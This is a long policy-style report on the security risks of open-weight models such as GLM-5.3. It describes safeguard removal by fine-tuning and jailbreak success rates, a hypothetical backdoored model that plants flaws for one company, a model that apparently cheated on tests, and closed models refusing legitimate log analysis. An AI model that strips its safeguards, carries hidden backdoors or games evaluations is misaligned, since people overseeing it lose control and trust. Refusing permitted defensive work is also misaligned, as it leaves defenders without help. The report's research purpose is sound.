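His hardware estimate is realistic. GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture, has 753 billion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 753 gigabytes, and eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Renting the chips at an assumed $3 each per hour would cost about $17,500 a month, which an organised criminal group could afford but most amateurs could not. Saxe expects criminals to sell one another access to privately hosted models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

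It is harder to show that monitoring held attackers back. They may have lacked the skill to use AI agents, or found that their older methods still worked. Monitoring did not deter everyone, since Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using Claude in their attacks. But those cases partly support Saxe, because Anthropic could see the attackers' activity and so describe what they had done.

Open-weight models other than GLM-5.2 were also useful to attackers. Soon after Kimi K2.7 Code was released, Lawfare judged that open-weight models were already speeding up offensive work for experts, although nobody could simply ask one to conduct a whole campaign. On this evidence, GLM-5.2 extended a change that had already begun.

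Saxe wants closed labs to make their best models much more widely available to defenders and the companies that build security products, even if some attackers gain access too. A provider can at least watch what those attackers do. He therefore thinks it was a mistake to withhold Mythos from most defenders when attackers could run GLM-5.2 unobserved. He does not conclude that governments should restrict open weights.

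### The case that open weights lower risk

Zhipu shares Saxe's objection to withholding strong models from defenders. According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu argues that trusted access, in which a developer gives sensitive abilities only to users it has vetted, leaves too much control with a few closed providers. It also argues that open-source developers and small security teams need advanced tools. These groups often maintain software that much larger organisations depend on. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) quotes Zhipu's slogan that an open world "must also have an open shield". When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it promised to audit selected open-source projects and provide a model for defensive work.

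An incident that July supports Zhipu's argument. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Hugging Face wanted a model to analyse the logs of the attack. Commercial closed models refused because of security concerns, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Filters can easily block legitimate work of this kind, because a detailed record of an attack looks much like instructions for one.

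Trusted access might have prevented the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack. Brockman now advises organisations to apply in advance for GPT-Daybreak-Blue, which OpenAI offers to approved teams for defensive work, and to practise using it before they need it. An organisation that has not applied in time may have to wait for approval during an attack. It could start using an open-weight model immediately if it had the hardware.

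Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, takes a similar view of defence. Fortune (2026) reports that he used his first post on X to share the July letter, whose signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. They also argue that being closed does not by itself make a model safe, because criminals can break into closed models or misuse them, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

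Outsiders can examine an open-weight model much more closely than a hosted one. Tse and colleagues note that some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights. Testers can also alter an open-weight model as an attacker would, while with a hosted model they can only send requests and read the answers.

Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of safety checks, gave selected partners early access and said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. These measures resemble the restricted releases it had criticised. Zhipu also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. In practice, it disagreed with the closed labs mainly about how long restrictions should last.

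Many supporters of open weights also profit from them. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and Zhipu uses its releases to attract customers and investors. Tom's Hardware found that all the model developers among the letter's original 25 signatories already published weights. The other signatories included server makers, cloud operators, software companies and investors. Axios suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights. Google and OpenAI are partial exceptions. They mostly sell closed models but signed within days, though signing did not commit them to publishing anything.

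### Concentration of power

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, thinks preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports her view in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article. If only a few companies controlled the best models, those companies, or a government with power over them, could decide who used the models, for what purposes and at what price. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* cites as an example the events of June 2026, when both the US government and Anthropic restricted what others could do with frontier models.

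Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that a single company once tried to control how people reached the web, and that Mozilla grew out of an open community's successful effort to stop it. He believes companies are now trying to control how people reach AI. Mozilla signed the July letter and promotes open AI, so it has a stake in this argument too.

Someone could accept this argument, still believe that open weights make cyberattacks more likely, and have to decide which danger was worse. The July letter's signatories also make the narrower security argument that dependence on a few closed models leaves society with single points of failure. But Tse and colleagues warn that popular open-weight models can create the same problem, because many products may share the flaws of one base model.

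Open weights also spread the power to use and alter a model much more widely than the power to train the next one. Amodei's greatest fear is also concentrated power, specifically that an authoritarian government could use superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or repress its people. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this danger because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. Seger supports openness but has argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

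### How models differ from open-source software

Supporters of open weights often compare them to Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. Many programmers look for flaws in Linux and fix them, so publishing the code can make it more secure. The signatories of the letter Nvidia published expect openness to improve models in the same way. But outsiders can do much less with weights than with code.

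| Task | Open-source program | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Read the code and test the program | Test the model and measure its inner workings |
| Explain it | Point to the lines that cause it | Often impossible to trace fully |
| Repair it | Change those lines | Train the model again, which may miss cases or cause new faults |
| Distribute the repair | Publish an update, which many systems install automatically | Publish new weights and hope that users switch |

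Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character password but never checks the length of what the user types. A programmer who reads the code can notice the missing check, add it and confirm that the program now handles longer passwords safely.

If someone trained a model to put a security flaw into any program it writes for one particular company, that behaviour would depend on patterns across billions of numbers, and the rule would not be written in any one of them. A tester who never mentioned the company might never see the behaviour.

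Readable code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its flaws. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Researchers can learn more from open weights than from a hosted service, because they can measure what happens inside the model as it works. They could also look for the causes of a fault if developers published the training data and code, but few developers of prominent models do.

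The comparison with Linux also covers only flaws in the model itself. Much of the concern about open weights is that someone will use a working model to attack others, and inspecting the model does not fix the vulnerabilities in the victim's server. For this risk, a closer comparison is Metasploit, an open-source collection of exploits that dates from 2003. Defenders use it to test their own systems, and attackers use it to break into other people's. The effect of such a tool on security depends on which side uses it better, regardless of how many people have read its code.

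### Judging each release by what it adds

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed assessing open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Their framework has six steps, which a model that can find flaws in hospital software can illustrate:

1. Identify the threat, including who might misuse the model and how. In this case, criminals might use it to break into hospitals and demand a ransom.
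2. Estimate the existing risk. Criminals already attack hospitals with stolen passwords, scanning tools and help from other models.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as backups, network monitoring and the speed at which hospitals install updates.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk by comparing what criminals can do with the new model and without it.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. The software's makers might be able to run the same model and repair the flaws it finds.
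6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. An analyst who expects hospitals to install repairs within a week will see less danger than one who expects it to take a year.

A study can mislead if it does not compare models with existing tools. Stanford HAI gives the example of a study by MIT researchers of what people could learn from language models about making bioweapons. The researchers did not compare this with what people could already find on the internet. Follow-up studies by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people who used only the internet.

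According to Princeton Engineering (2024), researchers who conducted a wider review also found very little evidence that open language models helped malicious users more than closed models or tools without AI did.

These findings concern the much weaker models of 2024 and earlier. Bengio and colleagues reported that companies' tests in 2025 raised concerns about biological weapons, so a low marginal risk in 2024 is weak evidence about the risk from a model published in late 2026.

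The method can also support a case against publication, as it does for the open image generators that people use to make synthetic child sexual abuse material. Bommasani told Tech Brew (2024) that these images also harm real victims. Police must identify which images show real children who need rescuing, and the number of investigators does not grow with the number of images.

The result often depends on what the analyst counts as already available. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it defended Fable 5 in June, noting that weaker models, including an open one, could find the same flaws. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to users it selected, so most attackers could not use it. An open model with the same abilities would greatly increase what they could do. Saxe applies the same point to models that anyone can pay to use. If the provider keeps records, attackers still gain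 from an equally capable model that they can run in private.

This complicates Tse and colleagues' suggestion that open models well below the closed frontier get light checks. If the best closed models are available only to vetted users, an open model could be well below them and still far exceed anything else attackers can get. Comparing the open model with the tools attackers already have would avoid this problem. Tse and colleagues recommend comparisons with existing tools, but note that most current evaluations lack them.

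The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, also considered marginal risk in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence of risks and benefits, evaluate it, and act if warranted. AI Frontiers takes a firmer position. It would have governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they posed an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure could reduce.

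Waiting for evidence has a drawback, because nobody can recall a published model, and proof that it caused harm can only influence decisions about later releases. Open models lag some months behind closed ones, so a government can test the best closed models to see what open ones may be able to do next. This makes the problem less serious, but only if someone is prepared to act on the warning before the open models are published.

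### How small additions accumulate

Bengio and colleagues raise another objection to judging releases one at a time. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, small increases in risk can add up to a large one over many releases, even if each release seems acceptable.

For example, suppose criminals carry out 1,000 successful break-ins a year, and each new model raises the current number by 5%. A regulator allows any release that would raise it by less than 10%.

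| Models released | Break-ins per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,050 |
| 5 | 1,276 |
| 10 | 1,629 |
| 20 | 2,653 |

Each model passes easily because the regulator compares it with a world that already contains all the earlier ones. Together, ten models raise the number of break-ins by 63%. A single company publishing at Zhipu's recent pace would release ten models in about a year and a half.

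The regulator could instead measure every model against the original 1,000 break-ins and allow a total increase of 25%. The fifth model would then fail. Its developer could fairly object that blocking it would prevent only about 61 break-ins a year, since the first four models would still be available. The regulator could track the total increase from a fixed starting point, but would still have to decide which developers should have to stop.

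The example also assumes that defences never improve. If better defences cut the number of break-ins by 5% after each release, ten releases would leave the total at about 975, slightly below where it began. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined growth in models' abilities has changed what is safe to publish. Developers would have to consider defences in that review as well.

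### The factual questions that divide them

Evidence could settle some of the disagreements, though not how much importance to give to the concentration of power. One that it could settle is how long open models take to match a restricted one. If the lag is a few months, trusted access gives defenders little time, and excluding small security teams is harder to justify. A longer lag would let selected defenders repair more flaws first and give governments more warning.

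The risk also depends on whether developers can build safeguards that still work after release. If they could, they would give up much less control by releasing the weights, and Amodei and AISI would have less reason for concern. Amodei thinks new training methods may make open-weight models safer. If people can easily remove the safeguards, developers and governments should judge a model by what it can do without them.

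Even without safeguards, a release could improve security if it helped defenders more than attackers. Which side gains more may depend on the field. Amodei's fear about biology and Brockman's hope about software could both be right, because a programmer can repair a program much faster than a country can develop and distribute a vaccine. The side that gains more may also change over time, if attackers benefit first and defenders catch up as they repair old software.

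The risks to people who run downloaded models matter most to the claim that openness protects small defenders. A small security team can benefit from outside researchers' work if they reliably find hidden behaviour and other flaws in these models, but otherwise the team may bring a new weakness into the network it is trying to protect.

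## Whether safeguards survive publication

A safeguard can survive publication only if the developer has built it into the weights. According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu described several layers of protection when it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training carries over to the model that people download.

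A closed developer can also adjust its filters after release. Anthropic's filters deliberately block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, a "safety margin" that makes harmful requests less likely to get through. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and it can change the margin as it learns how people use the model. A developer that publishes weights has to decide before release how readily the model should refuse.

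A model's weights can protect against misuse in two ways. The model can refuse to share dangerous information it has learned, or it can lack that information. An attacker can overcome refusals by changing the model's behaviour, which is usually easier than finding missing information and supplying it to the model.

### Why refusals are fragile

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when the developer trains it on trillions of tokens of text. The developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer examples. This later training changes how the model responds to some requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further and change its responses again.

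Casper and colleagues compare defences by how many steps of hostile training they withstand. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, using a small batch of examples. Researchers have consistently undone both the best refusal training and "unlearning", which tries to make a finished model forget a topic, within dozens of steps.

Some defences are designed to resist retraining, and their inventors often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. But when other researchers attacked these defences, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. One likely reason is that inventors prepare a model for a narrow range of attacks, while an attacker can choose any method. The defences that last longest also tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

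Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode them. A hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes could therefore make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards. At best, developers can make that retraining too expensive or difficult for most attackers. Refusals in current models fall well short of that, since people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them.

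### What tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 found

In July 2026, CAISI tested whether the unaltered GLM-5.2 model would refuse harmful requests. It first made 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

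GLM-5.2 behaved differently when nobody stated a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused.

The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both harmful and useful applications, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking tests on it. These results seem to conflict with CAISI's first result, but SaferAI's tasks may have been closer to CAISI's exploit tasks, which did not mention a crime.

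Refusals that depend on a stated purpose offer little protection, because an attacker can leave the purpose out. Developers cannot easily fix this by training the model to refuse more, since defenders make many of the same requests. A company that hosts its model can also consider the user's identity and earlier requests, but it has no reliable way to do so once someone has downloaded the model.

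CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, so a detailed but wrong answer would have counted against GLM-5.2. The result therefore does not show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

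The comparison with American models was also uneven. CAISI used those models through hosted services with the developers' filters in place, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without Zhipu's filters. These are realistic conditions for an attacker, but the comparison cannot show whether the results differed because Zhipu trained its model less carefully or because the American models had filters.

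Anthropic tested the safeguards on GLM-5.3, a model it had found could build complete exploits on its own. Fasano and colleagues reported in September that simple techniques got past these safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried three approaches, 50 times each, and that they succeeded in 64%, 92% and 100% of runs. With only 50 runs, the true success rate of the least successful approach could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 76%, but even at 50%, the safeguards would fail half the time.

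Only the approach with the 64% success rate could be tried on a hosted Claude model, which refused. The other two require control over the model that Anthropic does not give its customers. The 64% result is therefore the best indication of how well Zhipu's safeguards work against an ordinary user, while the higher success rates of the other two show what an attacker gains from having the weights.

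Anthropic also made an altered version of GLM-5.3, using about $4,400 of computing. The altered version refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% for the original. Its performance on science questions did not fall. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200. Other people posted modified versions online within days of the model's release.

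Anthropic benefits commercially from the conclusion that open weights are unsafe. But CAISI, which sells no models, also warned that its results were a lower bound on misuse, because people can remove refusals from any model they run themselves. As Vonk points out, Zhipu's two weeks of safety checks could have been genuine and still have produced safeguards that others could easily remove.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

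If refusals cannot last, a developer needs to know how dangerous its model would be without them. OpenAI tried to find out before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acted as a skilled, well-funded attacker would. They retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured how capable it had become.

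The team gave the model access to a web browser and trained it by trial and error on tasks related to creating biological threats. It also trained the model on "capture the flag" hacking challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. The team then compared the retrained model with other open-weight models and with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time.

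OpenAI's safety policy defines a "High" level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level in both biology and hacking, and the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3. The team concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

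Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on one test of the practical laboratory knowledge that scientists rarely write down. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

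The study is good evidence about what attackers could have done with gpt-oss soon after its release. OpenAI had the people who built the model and far more computing power than most criminals. If OpenAI could not train it to match o3, few outsiders were likely to do so that year.

The evidence weakens over time, even though the published weights never change. An attacker can later give the model better search tools or agent software, or train it on answers from a stronger model that did not exist in 2025. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of extra training, or more time to reason, can raise a model's abilities well above those its developer advertised.

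An older model also matters less once stronger ones are released. Someone looking for a model to misuse in late 2026 would have little reason to choose gpt-oss over GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's test may therefore overstate how much gpt-oss still adds to what attackers have, even if it understates what the model can eventually do.

More fundamentally, a failed attempt to make a model dangerous does not prove that nobody could succeed. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". According to Zhang, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively but could not confidently rule out, that same month, that the model would help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

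Zhang thinks developers should state which attackers they have in mind before testing. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A result that holds for a lone novice with a month may not hold for a funded team with several years. Time matters especially for open weights because an attacker can keep them indefinitely.

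### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

The filter worked in stages because examining every document closely would have taken too much computing power. A quick search for suspicious terms picked out documents that might be relevant, and a small language model then checked those more carefully. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

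The filtered models scored much lower on tests of the dangerous topics and as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them on text related to biological threats. The models remained resistant through as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 3,000 books. The best defences added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much training.

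Filtering training data lasts longer than refusal training because the attacker has to teach the model a subject, which takes much more data than changing its behaviour. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle may be collecting enough suitable text, and they do not know how much that would slow down a determined attacker.

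The study tested small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and larger models can learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. The team also measured the models' knowledge with questions about related topics, which is safer but less direct than testing whether a model can help make a weapon.

A filter also has to avoid removing too much. Suppose a collection of 10 million documents includes 10,000 dangerous ones. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous documents and wrongly removes 5% of the harmless ones would have these results:

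| | Dangerous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Removed | 9,900 | 499,500 |
| Left for training | 100 | 9,490,500 |

About 98% of the removed documents would be harmless, and 100 dangerous documents would still get through the filter. A stricter filter would catch more dangerous documents but discard even more useful text. O'Brien and colleagues' filter also removed many harmless documents. A developer that discovers a mistake only after a long training run may have to start again.

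Later evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite another study in which filtering sharply reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, but report that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers rarely publish enough information to compare filters. Several researchers, including both lead authors, worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and this review, so the review's generally favourable view of filtering is not an independent check on the original result.

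### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole area of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has not produced lasting safeguards when developers targeted narrower scientific topics, or tendencies such as writing abusive text. A model may be able to infer a missing detail from what it knows about the surrounding subject, so a developer has to remove enough of that subject to make the detail difficult to infer.

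Biology is a reasonable target for filtering training data. Much of the information that matters for making a dangerous pathogen comes from specialised experiments, and a model that has never read about them cannot easily deduce the results. Most users, such as programmers and lawyers, would not notice that the model knows little about virology, although a vaccine researcher might need a different one.

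Hacking skills are hard to separate from ordinary programming skills. Someone repairing a flaw must understand how it works, and often has to show that an attacker could exploit it. A model that can read unfamiliar code and test its ideas may learn to find flaws even if its developer removed every hacking manual from the training data. Removing enough programming knowledge to prevent this would ruin the model for many paying customers.

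This makes it hard to judge how much Moonshot AI achieved by cutting hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. A low score on hacking tests would show only that the published model had little training in hacking. To find out whether the safeguard can withstand tampering, someone would have to train the model on hacking tasks and measure how quickly it improved.

Even in biology, a model can use information it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Many current models can search the web and find such documents themselves. Hosted services can block these searches or withhold the results, but someone running a private copy can connect it to any search tool.

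Filtering may still help in this situation. Human experts are better than novices at finding relevant documents and recognising which are reliable, and the same could be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. O'Brien and colleagues found that an unlearning method stopped models from using supplied information, but retraining could undo this effect.

### Unsolved problems and checks before release

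Casper and colleagues' review lists 16 unsolved problems, several of which concern defences that would survive retraining. One proposal is to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, so that it gives useless instructions even when it no longer refuses. Current methods often fail when someone asks about the subject in a different way, and they can also cause errors about other things that depend on the changed facts.

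Other researchers are looking for ways to share a model without releasing all of it. A developer could publish most of the layers and keep the rest on its own server, where it could see and refuse requests. The user's computer would then have to exchange data with the server for every token, making the model slower. An attacker might also reconstruct the missing layers from this data.

Encryption could in principle let people run a model whose weights they cannot read. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, while leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or trillions. Special hardware could block unauthorised copies from running, but few people own such hardware, and the cost might exclude many of the smaller groups that benefit most from open models. Casper and colleagues see all of these methods as possible steps before a full release, since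 none would protect a model once anyone can download all its weights.

The review also covers methods for tracing models after release. A developer can hide an identifying mark in the weights, and researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone that one model descends from another. These methods could help a site such as Hugging Face find altered copies among the many models it hosts, but they would not reveal what someone does with a private copy.

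The clearest practical lesson is that developers could do more testing before release. Gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful abilities as a pre-release test. Their review supports several checks that developers could make now, although each leaves some questions open.

| Check before release | What it can reveal | What remains uncertain |
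|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model for harmful ability | How much a skilled attacker could gain | A defence that resists one method may fail against another |
| Test it with search and other tools | Whether missing knowledge still limits it | Later tools may be better |
| Fine-tune it on harmless data | Whether customers could weaken its refusals by accident | Results depend heavily on the data |
| Offer limited or hosted access first | How people try to misuse it | Attackers may wait for the weights |

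Researchers have not agreed on which attacks to test or how to measure the resources they require, so a developer could choose weak ones and report a reassuring result. Trying every attack would take too many resources. Casper and colleagues therefore want studies that compare many attacks and defences, to find a smaller set of attacks that catches most failures. Until such a set exists, outsiders can judge a developer's claim only if the developer publishes which attacks it tried, how much computing power it used and how well the retrained model performed.

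## GLM-5.3 and whether attackers or defenders gained more

GLM-5.3 was the first downloadable model to build complete exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. Outsiders soon found that they could easily bypass or remove its safeguards. If publishing such a model's weights is as dangerous as some people feared in April 2026, the harm should have started to appear that autumn.

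### The release and Zhipu's own figures

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but waited about two weeks to publish the weights while it ran safety checks and gave selected security partners early access. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

Zhipu made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, starting from the same base model. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported that Zhipu had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not planned for the model to become so much better at exploiting them. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another group with enough skill and computing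 power could have tried similar training.

On ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-building tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks within a two-hour limit and GLM-5.2 completed 29, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 completed 181. With six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247, so the extra time helped Mythos 5 more. All of these figures are Zhipu's own.

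Zhipu also opened a public register of flaws to support its claim that the model would help defenders. On 18 August the register listed 2,436 findings, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity, in 269 open-source projects. Some were in the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache projects. Only 53 findings, about 2%, were public, so outsiders could not check the rest. Secrecy is normal at this stage because it gives maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it.

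The register also credits people outside Zhipu with most of the findings. The security company Clouditera submitted 56% of them, and three other organisations submitted another 742. The total therefore reflects the work of several expert teams as well as the model's ability.

### Why 54% and 12% can both be right

Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), written for the hosting company Donweb, reported that the model built complete exploits in only 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, in Anthropic's tests. The figures are compatible because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

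ExploitBench divides the path from crashing a program to controlling it into 16 capabilities, grouped into five levels. A model earns all 16 points on a task if it can run any code it chooses. A model that earned 8 points on each of the 41 tasks would score 50% without completing a single exploit. One that earned 16 points on 20 tasks and none on the other 21 would score 49%, but would be far more useful to an attacker.

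In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the UK's AISI, published results that show how much the two measures can differ. The figures below come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Model | Share of points | Tasks reaching at least the middle level | Tasks reaching the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 52.1% | 31 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
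| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6% | 19 of 41 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.0% | 5 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

GLM-5.3 earned more than half the points but reached the top level on only a fifth of the tasks. Kimi K3 is a more extreme example. It scored 32% in a joint American and British evaluation in July but did not run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

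The number of attempts also affects the score. In its 17 September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. The model scored about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, compared with 8.34 in the Japanese test. CAISI allowed three attempts at each task and kept the best, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one. CAISI's method is closer to the situation of an attacker who can keep trying in private.

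The Japanese institute nearly concluded the opposite, because GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points in its first test, well below GLM-5.2. The staff then read the records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model, and the average rose to 8.34. A low score can therefore mean that the tester set the model up badly. Attackers can adjust their own software until it works, so one poor result is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish.

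There are also reasons to be cautious about high scores. The test runs only the part of Chrome that handles JavaScript, without the other protections in a real browser. Its flaws are already public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Models also often earn points by using a flaw other than the one the task specifies. According to noze, the share of points earned through the specified flaw ranged from 36% to 83%, depending on the model.

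Mythos Preview, the closed model in Anthropic's comparison, produced 56 complete exploits and GLM-5.3 produced 50. A difference of six in 410 attempts could easily be chance, so the two models were about equal on this test. Zhipu itself found GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5, but that is a newer and stronger model than Mythos Preview, and it scored 78.0% on ExploitBench.

### Longer attacks and remembered code

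An exploit is usually only one part of an intrusion. The AI security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out longer attacks in 13 simulated scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, complete steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular used the weights as Zhipu had published them, and that the model completed three of the scenarios at least once.

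This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The scenarios differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded once, but against a real company the failed attempts might have alerted someone.

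Irregular separately tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. Remembering the original program makes an added flaw easier to spot, but it would help much less with an undiscovered flaw in real software, because the original contains that flaw too.

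### Epoch's attacks on Firefox

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, avoided both problems by testing GLM-5.3 on a complete browser, with vulnerabilities that became known after the model's release. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI used the model to exploit the patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users.

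Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix as soon as the developers add it to the public code. But the fix doesn't protect users until they receive the next version of the browser. In the meantime, an attacker can study the change, work out which flaw it repairs and use that flaw to attack users.

The researchers asked GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. For each Firefox version, they gave the model only information that was public when that version came out. It produced such a page for each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The time limit was 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

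The preparation cost much more. Epoch spent over $100,000 in total on its Firefox work, including building a realistic offline test environment and running preliminary experiments. Few amateurs could afford that, but a criminal group could spread the cost over many attacks or sell the finished system.

The six successes are also weaker evidence than six independent tests would be, because the attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw from the patch gap with one other flaw that nobody had yet made public. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, so the same approach should be harder against later versions.

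Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though Epoch spent about $100,000 on those too. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They mentioned Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, before Moonshot said it had reduced that model's hacking ability.

### How long users are exposed

Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates. If a fix becomes public just after one update, users wait seven days for the next. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit can use it for the remaining five. The table gives the exposure for other waiting times, assuming users install each update immediately.

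| Time from public fix to update | Exposure if the exploit takes 2 days | Exposure if it takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 days | 13.5 days |
| 7 days | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 4 days | 2 days | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | None | 12 hours |

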